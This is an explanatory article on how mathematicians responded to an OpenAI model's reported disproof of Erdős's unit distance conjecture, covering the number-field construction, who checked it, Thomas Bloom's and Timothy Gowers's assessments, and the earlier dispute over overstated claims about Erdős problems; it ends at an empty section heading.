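# How mathematicians reacted to the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture

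## The conjecture, the disproof and who was asked to comment

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. For almost eighty years nobody proved him right or wrong. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased AI models had found a counterexample. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026), published alongside the announcement, Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians from outside the company gave a simplified proof and commented on it. Others responded in the press and on blogs through late May and June, and not all of them shared OpenAI's view of what it had achieved.

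### Counting the pairs

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* introduced the problem with the example of nine points. Set in a row, an inch apart, they form eight pairs at a distance of one inch. Arranged in a three-by-three grid, they form 12, six horizontal and six vertical. The maximum number of such pairs for nine points is 18, according to *The Erdős unit distance problem for small point sets* (Alexeev, Mixon and Parshall, 2024), which used thousands of hours of processor time to extend the list of exact answers to 21 points. For 22 points, the paper could only narrow the answer to 60 or 61.

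Finding the exact maximum for large n is infeasible, so mathematicians study how fast it grows. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives slightly fewer than 2n. In both, each point is one unit away from at most four others, however large n is. For the maximum to grow faster than linearly, the average number of these neighbors per point must increase without limit as n grows.

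Erdős managed this by shrinking the spacing of the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* works through the arithmetic. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point has partners five steps away along its row and column, and others three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That gives it 12 partners, compared with four in the plain grid. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². But a grid can be too fine for its number of points. In a 16-by-16 grid, the plain spacing yields 480 unit distances and a spacing of 1/5 yields 976, but 1/√65 yields only 912 because too many of the partners would fall outside the grid.

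The best spacings come from numbers with many different prime factors that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Each additional such prime doubles the number of partners, so 5·13 = 65 gives 16 and 5·13·17 = 1,105 gives 32. The product must stay below roughly n for the partners to fit inside the grid, and the product of the first k such primes grows about as fast as k^k. A grid of n points therefore allows only about log n / log log n doublings. This gives n^(1+c/log log n) unit distances for some constant c. Since log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent approaches 1.

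Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. Under the conjecture, the maximum number of unit distances is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The maximum would then grow more slowly than n^1.1, n^1.001 and every other n^(1+ε) with a fixed ε above zero. A disproof needs only one such ε, however small, and ever larger sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

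Erdős proved that the number of unit distances among n points is at most of order n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of radius one cross in at most two points. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this bound to n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since. *Erdős's unit distance problem and rigidity* (2025) gives a reason. If a unit circle is drawn around every point, each unit distance corresponds to a point lying on another point's circle. The known ways of counting these coincidences work just as well for points on straight lines, where n^(4/3) is the right answer, so a better bound needs an argument that fails for lines. The disproof does not change this upper bound, and the true rate of growth lies between that of the new construction and n^(4/3).

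### How the construction works

The points of Erdős's grid can be treated as complex numbers, with (a, b) written as a + bi. Points with whole-number coordinates become the Gaussian integers, and two points are one unit apart when their difference has length 1. Numbers of length 1 come from primes that split into mirror-image factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors are equally long, so dividing one by the other gives a number of length 1, (3 + 4i)/5, which is the 3-4-5 triangle again. Each splitting prime adds a choice between two factors, which produces the doubling. It also makes the denominator larger, so the grid has to be finer and contain more points.

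All of this happens inside one number field, meaning the rational numbers enlarged by the roots of a polynomial (here by i, a root of x² + 1). Erdős used more and more primes within that field, while the OpenAI model fixed the primes and used fields of increasing degree, a measure of how much larger a field is than the rationals. In a field of high degree, a single ordinary prime can split into many factors. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues needs only the prime 101 and has four steps.

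1. Build an endless chain of larger and larger fields, a class field tower, in which 101 always splits as far as the degree allows. Only the primes from 2 to 17 may have repeated factors in these fields. This keeps the complexity of each field, relative to its degree, below 2·3·5·7·11·13·17 = 510,510. That such a chain never ends is a consequence of a theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich: it suffices that the group of symmetries of the tower has at most d²/4 relations, where d is its number of generators. Here d is five, there are at most six relations, and 25/4 is 6.25.

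2. Produce numbers of length 1. In a field of degree 2f, the prime 101 splits into f mirror-image pairs, and an independent choice in each pair gives a number of combinations that grows exponentially with f. The factors in such fields are ideals, which stand in for prime numbers that may not exist there, and they fall into classes. Two combinations in the same class yield an actual number of length 1. The number of classes can also grow exponentially with f, but the bounded complexity caps its rate of growth. If one allows high enough powers of the factors of 101, the combinations outnumber the classes by whatever margin the proof needs, and so a great many of them must share a class.

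3. Turn the field into a lattice. There are several ways to place a number field in the complex plane, much as √2 can stand for either 1.414… or −1.414…. For these fields there are f ways, leaving aside mirror images. Recording all f positions of a number at once makes it a point in a space of 2f dimensions, and the whole numbers of the field, divided by a fixed power of 101, form a regular lattice there. In fields of this type (CM fields) a number with length 1 in one position has length 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a lattice point therefore moves it only a short way.

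4. Cut out all the lattice points in a bounded region and keep just one of the f positions of each. This projects the lattice onto the plane. No two points land on the same spot, and the steps from step 2 still have length exactly 1.

The number of points is at most A^f and the average number of partners per point is at least B^f, where A and B are constants above 1 that are the same at every level of the tower. So the average number of partners is at least the number of points raised to a fixed power ε, however large f becomes.

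The model's own version was somewhat more complicated, with several fixed primes and towers built from cubic rather than quadratic fields. Will Sawin of Princeton suggested using a single prime after reading the proof. Sawin (2026) writes in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* that the switch to quadratic fields followed a suggestion by Victor Wang, another of the nine. Coding theorists had long used endless towers to build high-dimensional lattices. Alon and colleagues single out letting the degree go to infinity in this counting problem as the novel step.

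Nobody can draw the resulting point sets in any useful way. Understanding AI presents a smaller set, built on a similar plan, that has 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances. A square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. The new construction has more unit distances than a square grid only when the number of points is enormous.

### What an exponent of 1 + 6.24·10^-38 means

The original AI proof showed that some ε exists but did not give its value. Alon and colleagues calculated the constants in their simplified proof and obtained an exponent of about 1 + 6.24·10^-38.

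For n^ε to reach 2, log₁₀ n must equal log₁₀ 2 divided by ε, or 0.301 / (6.24·10^-38), which is about 4.8·10^36. So n has about 5·10^36 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. At that size the bound guarantees 2n unit distances, and a plain square grid has almost as many. To overtake Erdős's finer grid, n must be far larger, because ε has to exceed c/log log n. With c at about 0.69, its value for the best grids when n is large, the number of digits of n would itself have about 5·10^36 digits.

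ε is this small partly because the proof was not meant to optimise it. The proof needs a high power of the factors of 101 and uses the lowest one that works, roughly 7.6·10^17. Doubling that power in the same formula raises ε to about 2.5·10^-20. Sawin did try to optimise ε and reached an exponent of 1.014. With that value, n^ε passes 2 at around 2·10^21 points.

Erdős's conjecture, though, ruled out every fixed ε above zero, so proving that one exists is enough to disprove it, whether ε is 10^-38 or 0.014.

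### From the model's output to the announcement

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this question. Its staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, the more than 1,000 questions by Erdős that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, lists on his website. The company's paper names no individual authors, but Sawin writes that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified that the output was correct. The day after the announcement, Scientific American reported that the run had taken place "two weeks ago", which would be around 7 May. That is consistent with the companion paper, whose reference list gives 9 May as the access date for the problem's web page.

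Outsiders received an edited version of what the model had written. According to a footnote by Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people at OpenAI then improved the exposition with Codex, the company's coding agent. Scientific American reports that no outside expert had seen the original output. The experts had an edited version of the chain of thought, the written working that a reasoning model produces before its answer, and OpenAI later published an abridged one.

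Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich theory. He writes in the companion paper that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, heard the news on a Zoom call from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, and the next morning Gowers and the other authors received an email about it. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because in October 2025 Bubeck and a colleague had said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*, Bubeck backed down after Bloom and others pointed out that the solutions were already in the literature. Bloom was also among the people OpenAI asked to comment on the disproof seven months later.

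Any competent number theorist can check the proof by reading a few pages, but it is harder for outsiders to establish how little help the model had. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch discussed this on 24 May in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026). He noted that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the proof AI-assisted rather than AI-generated, but he himself favoured "AI-generated" because he trusted the nine authors. In the discussion under the post, one reader pointed out that OpenAI's paper includes the prompt, which was written by an AI and asks for the conjecture to be proved or disproved. A sceptic replied, without evidence, that the staff must have tuned the system through many failed attempts before that prompt worked. The nine authors had not watched the run, so they were relying on OpenAI's account of how much help the model had.

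Later results give less reason to attribute the disproof to heavy tuning. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. In September, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) described a system of many cooperating agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that arrived at the same central design without internet access. Neither case repeats what OpenAI reported, because Ma gave the model a hint and the Colosseum run took 15 rounds, carrying partial results and failed attempts from one to the next, on a problem its developers already knew had a counterexample. Still, models that OpenAI had not prepared for the purpose could evidently find the approach. OpenAI also reran its own model on the problem with varying amounts of computation, and by Understanding AI's reading of the published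 chart, the model succeeds about half the time with the most computation.

### Invited and independent comment

OpenAI chose who saw the proof before 20 May, which determined who could comment first. Scientific American reports that the company solicited the nine commentaries and that the mathematicians wrote them without its direct involvement.

The group was well suited to checking the proof, since Litt, Sawin, Wang, Arul Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman and Melanie Matchett Wood could all follow the algebraic number theory. But several of them had little or no previous experience with the problem. In the companion paper, Shankar and Wood say they had never come across it, Litt had seen it on Bloom's website but knew little of its history, and Wang had not thought much about it since hearing lectures more than ten years earlier. Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample. Gowers had given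 the problem a little thought, and he says he lacks the background to assess the disproof in detail. Only Bloom and Noga Alon of Princeton write as if they have known the problem for a long time. The support of nine such mathematicians is excellent evidence that the proof is correct, but only two or three of them offer relevant testimony on how much it matters to discrete geometry.

They are also not a representative sample of the profession, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether anyone declined to take part. Still, some of those invited were critical. Wood complains in the companion paper of missing citations, and Wang asks whether mathematicians ever meant their papers to serve AI companies in this way. OpenAI's own selection of comments is more favorable. In the running text of its announcement, the company quotes Bloom's "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof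 has taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, but leaves out his next paragraph, where he expects some in the field to be disappointed by how little they learn from it.

Much of the press coverage then repeated comments from the same mathematicians. Live Science and The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* both reported Gowers's remark that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field. Scientific American did its own interviews, in which Litt and Wood were franker than in their written comments, but both were among the nine. By 8 June the emphasis had shifted. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, took the result as correct and wrote about how it strains the norms for checking proofs, giving credit and keeping research open.

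Uninvited opinions appeared in blogs and columns. Besides Gasarch, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about the result in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, posted on 27 May, which drew more than 200 comments. The Mathematical Association of America published a column on its site, *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*. Although Aaronson mentions that Chen is his former student, these writers owed OpenAI no courtesy for early access and were free to be rude, as some of their commenters were. But they had no separate information. Gasarch relied on the nine authors, the MAA column lists Scientific American's article among its sources, and all of them took their account of the run from OpenAI.

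OpenAI says it tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but it did not say in its announcement how many problems there were or how many the model failed to solve. Those figures would have helped everyone judge the result, and no mathematician outside the company could supply them. Aaronson supposes that there were hundreds of problems the model did not solve, but asks whether the same isn't true of human mathematicians.

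## Specialists in the problem: Alon, Bloom, Rudnev and Linusson

People in combinatorics and discrete geometry were surprised that an AI had settled a problem on which their field had been stuck for decades, and that Erdős had been wrong. Noga Alon found both surprising. Thomas Bloom was amazed that an AI had done it, but a little less impressed once he learned that the result was a counterexample.

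János Pach of the Rényi Institute in Budapest, who was not one of the nine commentators, co-wrote *Research Problems in Discrete Geometry*, an influential collection that calls the unit distance problem "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry". In July the Rényi Institute (2026) published an extract from his essay on the disproof. Pach writes that something like this was clearly going to happen sooner or later, but that few had expected it so soon. He expects AI to become much better than people at solving specific problems, but thinks it will be quite some time before it can take over asking good questions.

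Misha Rudnev of the University of Bristol, who works on closely related counting problems, reportedly told New Scientist that he had not expected a solution in his lifetime. A reaction attributed to Svante Linusson, a mathematics professor at KTH in Stockholm, has no traceable source, so it does not show what he thought. Alon and Bloom explained their views at much greater length.

### Noga Alon on a problem everyone had tried

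Alon heard Erdős mention the problem in several lectures. In his part of the companion paper he wrote with colleagues, he says that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has probably thought about it, along with many from other areas. His point is that this problem did not stay open for lack of attention, as many Erdős problems did. He calls the solution an outstanding achievement and says the AI succeeded where "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed".

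Bloom thinks most of the human effort went into trying to prove the conjecture. Because the conjecture is false, those attempts were bound to fail, and their failure reveals little about how hard it was to find a counterexample. The attempts do show that generations of able people cared about the question and that very few found a reason to doubt the expected answer.

Alon also objects to treating the problem as a recreational puzzle. Two points (a, b) and (c, d) are one unit apart when (a − c)² + (b − d)² = 1, so the coordinates of a set with many unit distances solve many polynomial equations at once. Algebraic geometry studies such systems. If this kind of system has a solution in real numbers, it also has one in algebraic numbers, which are the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The coordinates of a set with the most unit distances for its size can therefore always be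 chosen from some number field.

A similar observation appears in the model's chain of thought, quoted in the companion paper, along with the suggestion that the degree of the field might be enormous and that this could be "a source of possible counterexamples". Alon had made the general connection between such problems and number theory before. He, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had also studied the unit distance problem for other ways of measuring length, and they found that ordinary distance behaves rather differently from a typical alternative. He was still surprised that the conjecture was false.

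Alon had only brief experience with current AI tools when he wrote this, but the disproof convinced him that their potential effect on research is hard to overestimate. By August he had stopped trying to solve Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He estimates that he has solved a few dozen in his career, but said "there is no point anymore" now that AI has started to solve them.

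Alon could still find many problems that no AI has answered. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows 645 still open on 17 October 2026 and 576 resolved, only 11 more than Quanta Magazine gave in early August. In May, a team at Google DeepMind reported that its best agent had solved 9 of the 353 open problems it tried, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. But Alon seems to have lost his reason to spend months on a problem, since a machine may answer it first.

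Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active contributors to Bloom's website, feels differently. He works for a customer service company, never finished his master's degree in mathematics, and says he is no match for current AI systems. He carries on because he enjoys it, and compares himself to someone who plays the piano without wanting a machine to play it better. AI has also brought him collaborators and more results. Alon isn't against the tools, and expects many and perhaps most good mathematicians to use them.

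### Why the field expected Erdős to be right

Most mathematicians assumed the conjecture was true, as Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* also reports. The case for it was fairly thin. Nobody had found anything substantially better than Erdős's grid, and Erdős still believed in the upper bound. Bloom suspects that each decade without an improvement encouraged him. But the absence of counterexamples is weak support for a conjecture if people who accept it seldom look for them.

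Another argument came from the distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points can determine. If the unit distance conjecture is true, no distance occurs more than n^(1+o(1)) times among the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points, so there must be at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances, which is almost n. Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved this consequence without assuming the conjecture, with a lower bound of order n/log n.

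Timothy Gowers admits in the companion paper that, because this consequence had turned out to be true, he thought somebody would probably prove the conjecture eventually too, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. But a false statement can have true consequences. A set of points may repeat one distance very often and still contain many others, and the disproof does not affect Guth and Katz's theorem.

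Erdős may have been more careful than his followers. In 1982 he offered $300 for a proof or disproof of the upper bound n^(1+o(1)). Bloom notes that Erdős elsewhere called the bound very difficult to prove if it was true, and suggests that he may have allowed for a surprising construction because he had missed many before. By 1995 the published prize was $500, again for either answer. Bloom therefore says without hesitation that the AI has solved a $500 Erdős problem.

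Bloom uses the prize as a rough measure of how much Erdős cared. It is rough because the increase from $300 to $500 did little more than keep up with inflation. American prices rose by nearly 60 per cent between 1982 and 1995, which made $300 about $475. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős's prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 into the thousands, and a foundation in Iowa has promised to honour them since his death in 1996. Bloom's website, Erdős Problems, lists the same $500 prize for the distinct distances problem.

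The website listed the conjecture in a sharper form than the $300 question of 1982. Its upper bound of n^(1+O(1/log log n)) would mean that the grid was best possible up to the constant in the exponent. A construction could have beaten that bound with an exponent that still tended to 1, which would have refuted the sharper form but left the $300 question open. The AI's construction settles both because its exponent stays a fixed amount above 1.

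### Bloom's quarrel with OpenAI in October 2025

Bloom had publicly contradicted OpenAI about Erdős problems seven months before he endorsed the disproof. He had started his list of the problems in early 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to remember which ones people had solved. He hoped that modern techniques would resolve the obscure questions and leave a core of hard ones to mark the limits of current knowledge. An entry marked "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

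In the autumn of 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney found Problem 339 on the site and thought it looked too easy to have stayed open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems. Both later checked the disproof inside OpenAI.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* follows what happened on social media. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions that he had not known about. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old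 Math Problem*, which quotes TechCrunch's report, recalls that Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two prominent AI researchers at rival companies, taunted OpenAI over the claim and that Weil took his post down.

Searching the literature is useful work, and the ten references improved Bloom's database. Weil was wrong to present that search as the discovery of new mathematics. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, goes too far the other way when she writes that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them "as its own". Sawhney wanted to know whether there was a reference, and he learned from the model's answer that there was one.

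Others made the same kind of mistake without a company publicizing it. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student who worked with a friend on AI solutions, announced on Bloom's site that a language model had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had dealt with it in a 1977 paper.

That danger hardly arose with the unit distance problem. Bloom's page for it, Problem 90, lists 14 places where Erdős discussed it, and mathematicians would have noticed a solution to one of the best-known questions in the subject. Bloom's support in May was still valuable to OpenAI, because he knew how such claims go wrong and had shown that he would say so in public.

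### The top-ten list of 16 April

By the spring of 2026, AI systems were producing real solutions to Erdős problems. In January, Barreto and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier proof. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used its Gemini model to go through 700 open problems, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more.

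These successes led some people to conclude that Erdős's problems were trivial and were still open only because nobody had tried them. Bloom disagreed, and on 16 April he published a blog post with the partly joking title "Top 10 Erdős Problems" to show how much serious mathematics had come out of the best ones. The unit distance problem was the only one on his list from discrete geometry. He had also considered the distinct distances problem, but Guth and Katz had nearly solved it, and he wanted a natural question that had resisted proof for decades.

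Bloom believed that AI would eventually make some progress on at least a couple of the ten problems on his list. OpenAI's model found its counterexample around three weeks after he posted the list, and the company announced it just over a month after. He was far off about the timing, even though he saw the new AI solutions as they came in.

One possible reason is that he had been watching weaker systems. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that, before May, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, even though several companies were paying attention to the problems. He could judge those models from their output on his site, but he had no comparable record for OpenAI's unreleased model.

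### Bloom's four conditions

Bloom was slightly less surprised when he heard that the result was a counterexample. He writes that a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible". Gowers had at first thought it was a proof, and was relieved to learn otherwise. Bloom's surprise diminished further when he saw that the construction was a natural generalisation of Erdős's grid, though it was highly non-trivial and seemed natural only in hindsight.

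He then asks why no human had found it, and answers that one good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions. They would have had to spend significant time on the unit distance problem, and seriously try to disprove the conjecture despite Erdős's well-known opinion. They would also have had to think other number fields were worth exploring at length, and know enough class field theory, which describes certain extensions of number fields, to recognise that existing theorems supplied the infinite towers they wanted.

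None of these is especially rare alone, but few people combined them. Combinatorial geometers had thought about the problem, but they mostly believed the conjecture, and class field theory is not usually part of their training. Several of the nine commentators knew the number theory but had hardly looked at the problem. Bloom cites remarks by Will Sawin and Jacob Tsimerman to illustrate how someone could start on the right approach and decide that it would never work.

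This explanation makes the long delay less mysterious and accounts for how quickly people could work with the idea once they had it. According to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, Sawin received OpenAI's email on a Friday night or Saturday morning, thought about it all weekend, and by Monday had decided to write up an improvement. He already had the necessary background. Improving a known construction is easier than finding one, so we can't infer from his weekend how long he would have needed without the AI's proof.

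Bloom says that the AI met all four conditions, but OpenAI had helped with two of them. The company chose to run the model on the problem and paid for the computation, so the model did not have to decide whether to spend part of a career on it, as a mathematician would. The prompt also asked for either a proof or a disproof, without favoring the more popular answer. Still, the model had learned from a literature that mostly agreed with Erdős, and it had to pursue a counterexample far enough to find one. The model also supplied the idea of using number fields of growing degree and the knowledge needed to make it work.

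Bloom sees this as part of a pattern. He thinks AI gets its most surprising results by combining knowledge of a vast range of techniques with persistence in approaches that a person might dismiss as a waste of time. This is an advantage even if each step looks natural afterwards, because mathematicians don't have time to try every unpromising generalisation of every known construction.

He said in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), published nine days after the announcement, that AI did much better in some areas of mathematics than in others. As far as he knew, it had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field that relates different parts of mathematics to each other. Erdős's questions lie mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models had made the most progress.

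### A "moderated yes"

Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof has taught mathematicians anything new, because of what it shows about number theory. Erdős's grid needs only number theory from a first course, while the new construction needs infinite towers of fields. Bloom concludes that number theory is much more relevant to such geometric questions than people suspected, and that the number theory involved can be very deep.

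Bloom expected algebraic number theorists to look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry in the following months. He soon did similar work himself in a neighbouring area. On 27 May, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) used number fields of growing degree to disprove the real-number version of another of Erdős's famous conjectures. Bloom also predicted that AI would resolve long-standing problems in many other areas over the coming months and years. By 1 August OpenAI had announced ten further mathematical advances by a later unreleased model, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

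Bloom's reservation is that the disproof contains no powerful new geometric tools or unsuspected structural results. A structural result would describe what every set with very many unit distances must look like, whereas the construction provides one family of examples. Bloom thinks a proof of the conjecture would probably have required such advances, which is why he expects disappointment in the field.

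The specialists had hoped for an advance like Guth and Katz's work on distinct distances, which brought new and unexpected tools into combinatorial geometry that mathematicians then used to solve many other problems. The unit distance conjecture seemed to need another such advance, because a proof would have had to exploit something that distinguishes unit circles from straight lines. The counterexample avoids that difficulty.

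As a result, geometers are no closer to improving the upper bound proved in 1984, though they now know that its exponent can't be lowered to 1. Bloom doesn't dwell on the disappointment, and expects the construction and its ideas to have a major impact in discrete geometry.

### The human part

Bloom asks readers not to overlook what people did after the AI had finished. He writes that the original proof was completely valid, but that researchers at OpenAI and outside mathematicians improved it significantly. The improvements included Sawin's idea of using a single prime and, within weeks, his far larger exponent. Pach describes the original paper as entirely the creation of AI and fit to appear unchanged in any leading journal. The first claim is a little too strong, since people at OpenAI had worked on the exposition with the company's coding agent. Otherwise the two views are compatible,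 because the human changes simplified the argument and strengthened the result, but the original proof had already disproved the conjecture.

What Bloom sees on his website helps explain why he insists on digesting proofs. People with little mathematical background have an AI write a proof, check it and turn it into a paper that may run to 100 or 200 pages. "No human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he told Quanta Magazine. The disproof did get read, because OpenAI could ask leading number theorists to read it and they thought it worth their time.

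He also sees a benefit in automating some of the work. He told Physics World that particle physicists do not take each measurement by hand, that mathematics has had no similar automation, and that the time and attention needed to prove theorems may have been a bottleneck. If AI removes it, there will instead be a shortage of people able to understand the proofs.

That work continued, at least for the unit distance problem. Bloom wrote an exposition on his blog, and in July Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, posted *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, in which he tries to recover the results with as little algebraic number theory as possible. He did this as an exercise for himself, and used AI tools to produce initial summaries of the arguments and to help him with the fundamentals of algebraic number theory.

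## Timothy Gowers: why a counterexample came as a relief

Timothy Gowers spent an evening in May believing that an AI had proved the unit distance conjecture. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had told him about the result on a Zoom call late that afternoon, and Gowers misunderstood, thinking the model had proved Erdős's conjectured upper bound of n^(1+o(1)). In his section of the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, he recalls revising his view of the world that evening, because if AI could find such a proof, it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". He learned from an email the next morning that the model had disproved the conjecture, and this was "a big relief".

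His relief is a little odd, because the result would have been a milestone whether it was a proof or a counterexample. Gowers calls the conjecture the first famous open problem, at least in his mathematical circles, that an AI has solved with no human intervention after being given the question. He runs a research group in automatic theorem proving at Cambridge that studies, among other things, what makes a mathematical problem difficult. In much of his commentary, he tries to work out whether his relief was justified.

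### What a proof would have required

When Gowers knew nothing about the solution, he found it easier to imagine a model that still lacked some essential mathematical abilities finding a counterexample than a proof, since a computer might find a counterexample without "deep insight" by trying lots of things and eventually getting lucky. He adds that he isn't saying this is what happened.

Gowers found a proof harder to imagine in that way. The conjecture had remained open even after Guth and Katz's work on distinct distances, so a proof seemed to need another major idea. An AI that could produce such an idea would have disturbed him.

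Guth and Katz's argument gives a sense of what he had in mind, because someone looking at a set of dots on paper would have no obvious reason to try any of its steps. If two pairs of points are the same distance apart, some rotation or shift of the plane carries one pair onto the other. György Elekes and Micha Sharir had found a way to record each of these motions as a point in three-dimensional space, so that all the motions taking one point to another form a line. A question about distances in the plane then becomes a question about how often lines in space meet. Guth and Katz answered it by dividing the space with a surface on which a polynomial equals zero, and by using nineteenth-century geometry to handle cases where many lines lie on one surface.

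### Counting the hints

Gowers wanted a way to compare the difficulty of such proofs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program prints them, while a million random digits have high complexity. In discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri, Gowers arrived at a version for proofs, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". It measures the difficulty of a proof by the length, in bits, of the shortest sequence of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. The hints can leave out whatever the experts already know or can work out as an exercise, so a proof hundreds of pages long can still have low complexity.

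This first version is flawed because an expert can always do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possible hints. Gowers therefore changes the measure to something like 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof given the hints.

For example, suppose that one proof needs 10 bits of hints and another needs 30. Trying a sequence takes a minute, and finishing either proof with the right sequence takes a week, or 10,080 minutes. There are 1,024 sequences of 10 bits, so the first proof takes 11,104 minutes, or just under eight days, and most of that is the week spent finishing it. The second proof has just over a billion possible sequences, which take about 2,000 years to try, so the extra week is negligible. Tripling the length of the hints makes the proof take nearly 100,000 times as long.

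Fuller hints usually shorten t, but each additional bit doubles the other term, so the best hint sequence is a compromise between the two.

One minute per sequence is optimistic, since a mathematician may follow a bad idea for days before giving it up. Gowers admits that the formula leaves out the time needed to explore possible hints and says one can adjust for this. If each of the 1,024 sequences in the example took a week to rule out, the search would take almost 20 years.

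The formula also suggests how much a machine gains from speed alone. A machine that can try a thousand times as many sequences as a person in the same time needs about ten fewer bits of hints, and one that can try a million times as many needs about twenty fewer. So a machine that is much faster than a person but has no more insight should have a large advantage on proofs that need short hints and hardly any on proofs that need long ones.

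Gowers also corrects for hints that are short but surprising. Some simple proofs take a long time to find because they involve ideas that have "no right to work" or that come from a distant area of mathematics. He doesn't give a formula for this correction, but information theory has a standard one, in which learning that something of probability p is true gives log₂(1/p) bits of information. That is one bit if the expert thought it as likely as not, four bits if the expert gave it a chance of 1 in 16, and about ten bits at 1 in 1,000.

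### Three hints for the disproof

Gowers imagines the hints as parts of a question on an exercise sheet. He measures their length with an imagined "hint book" in which the hints that are useful most often have the shortest codes.

His first hint is to look for a counterexample. The book might use 0 for "look for a counterexample" and 1 for "look for a proof", so this hint would take up one bit. But Gowers had been fairly sure that the conjecture was true and had never thought of trying to disprove it, so to him the hint was worth more than one bit. OpenAI's neutral prompt didn't contain this hint, but even a neutral prompt would have helped a mathematician in Gowers's position.

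The second hint, in the wording of Alon and colleagues, is "Take the best known construction and generalize it." It is so generic that its code would be very short, yet Gowers thinks it would be enough for a mathematician to make significant progress. Once you treat the points of Erdős's grid as Gaussian integers, it is natural to try the integers of other number fields. This leads quite quickly to the fields the model used, which come from adding i to a larger field L whose numbers are real however L is embedded in the complex plane.

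The details get harder here, and Gowers asked Will Sawin for the third hint. Sawin proposed trying number fields of increasing degree while keeping the norms of the prime ideals, a measure of their size, below a fixed bound. This hint is the least obvious of the three, since by Sawin's calculation any single field only gives Erdős's old bound again. Gowers thinks even this hint could have a fairly short code, because number fields are already in use by then and the first half of the hint amounts to asking for "a non-uniform version" of the earlier aim. Sawin thought the hint would have helped a great deal, but probably not enough to make the rest of the proof an exercise.

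Gowers's impression is that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short, even allowing for surprise and a few more hints. Many of the ideas were already in the literature, so an expert who knows the relevant papers would need no hint for those, and anyone else would need only a generic instruction to look something up.

Gowers suspects that Guth and Katz's proof would need a sequence "quite a bit longer", because it has several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. If so, his relief was partly justified, because AI might have an advantage in certain styles of problem without being about to overtake mathematicians in general. Like Bloom, he credits AI with wide knowledge and the time to pursue unlikely ideas, but he adds that these may be enough only when the proofs are not too complex.

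### How one might test the measure

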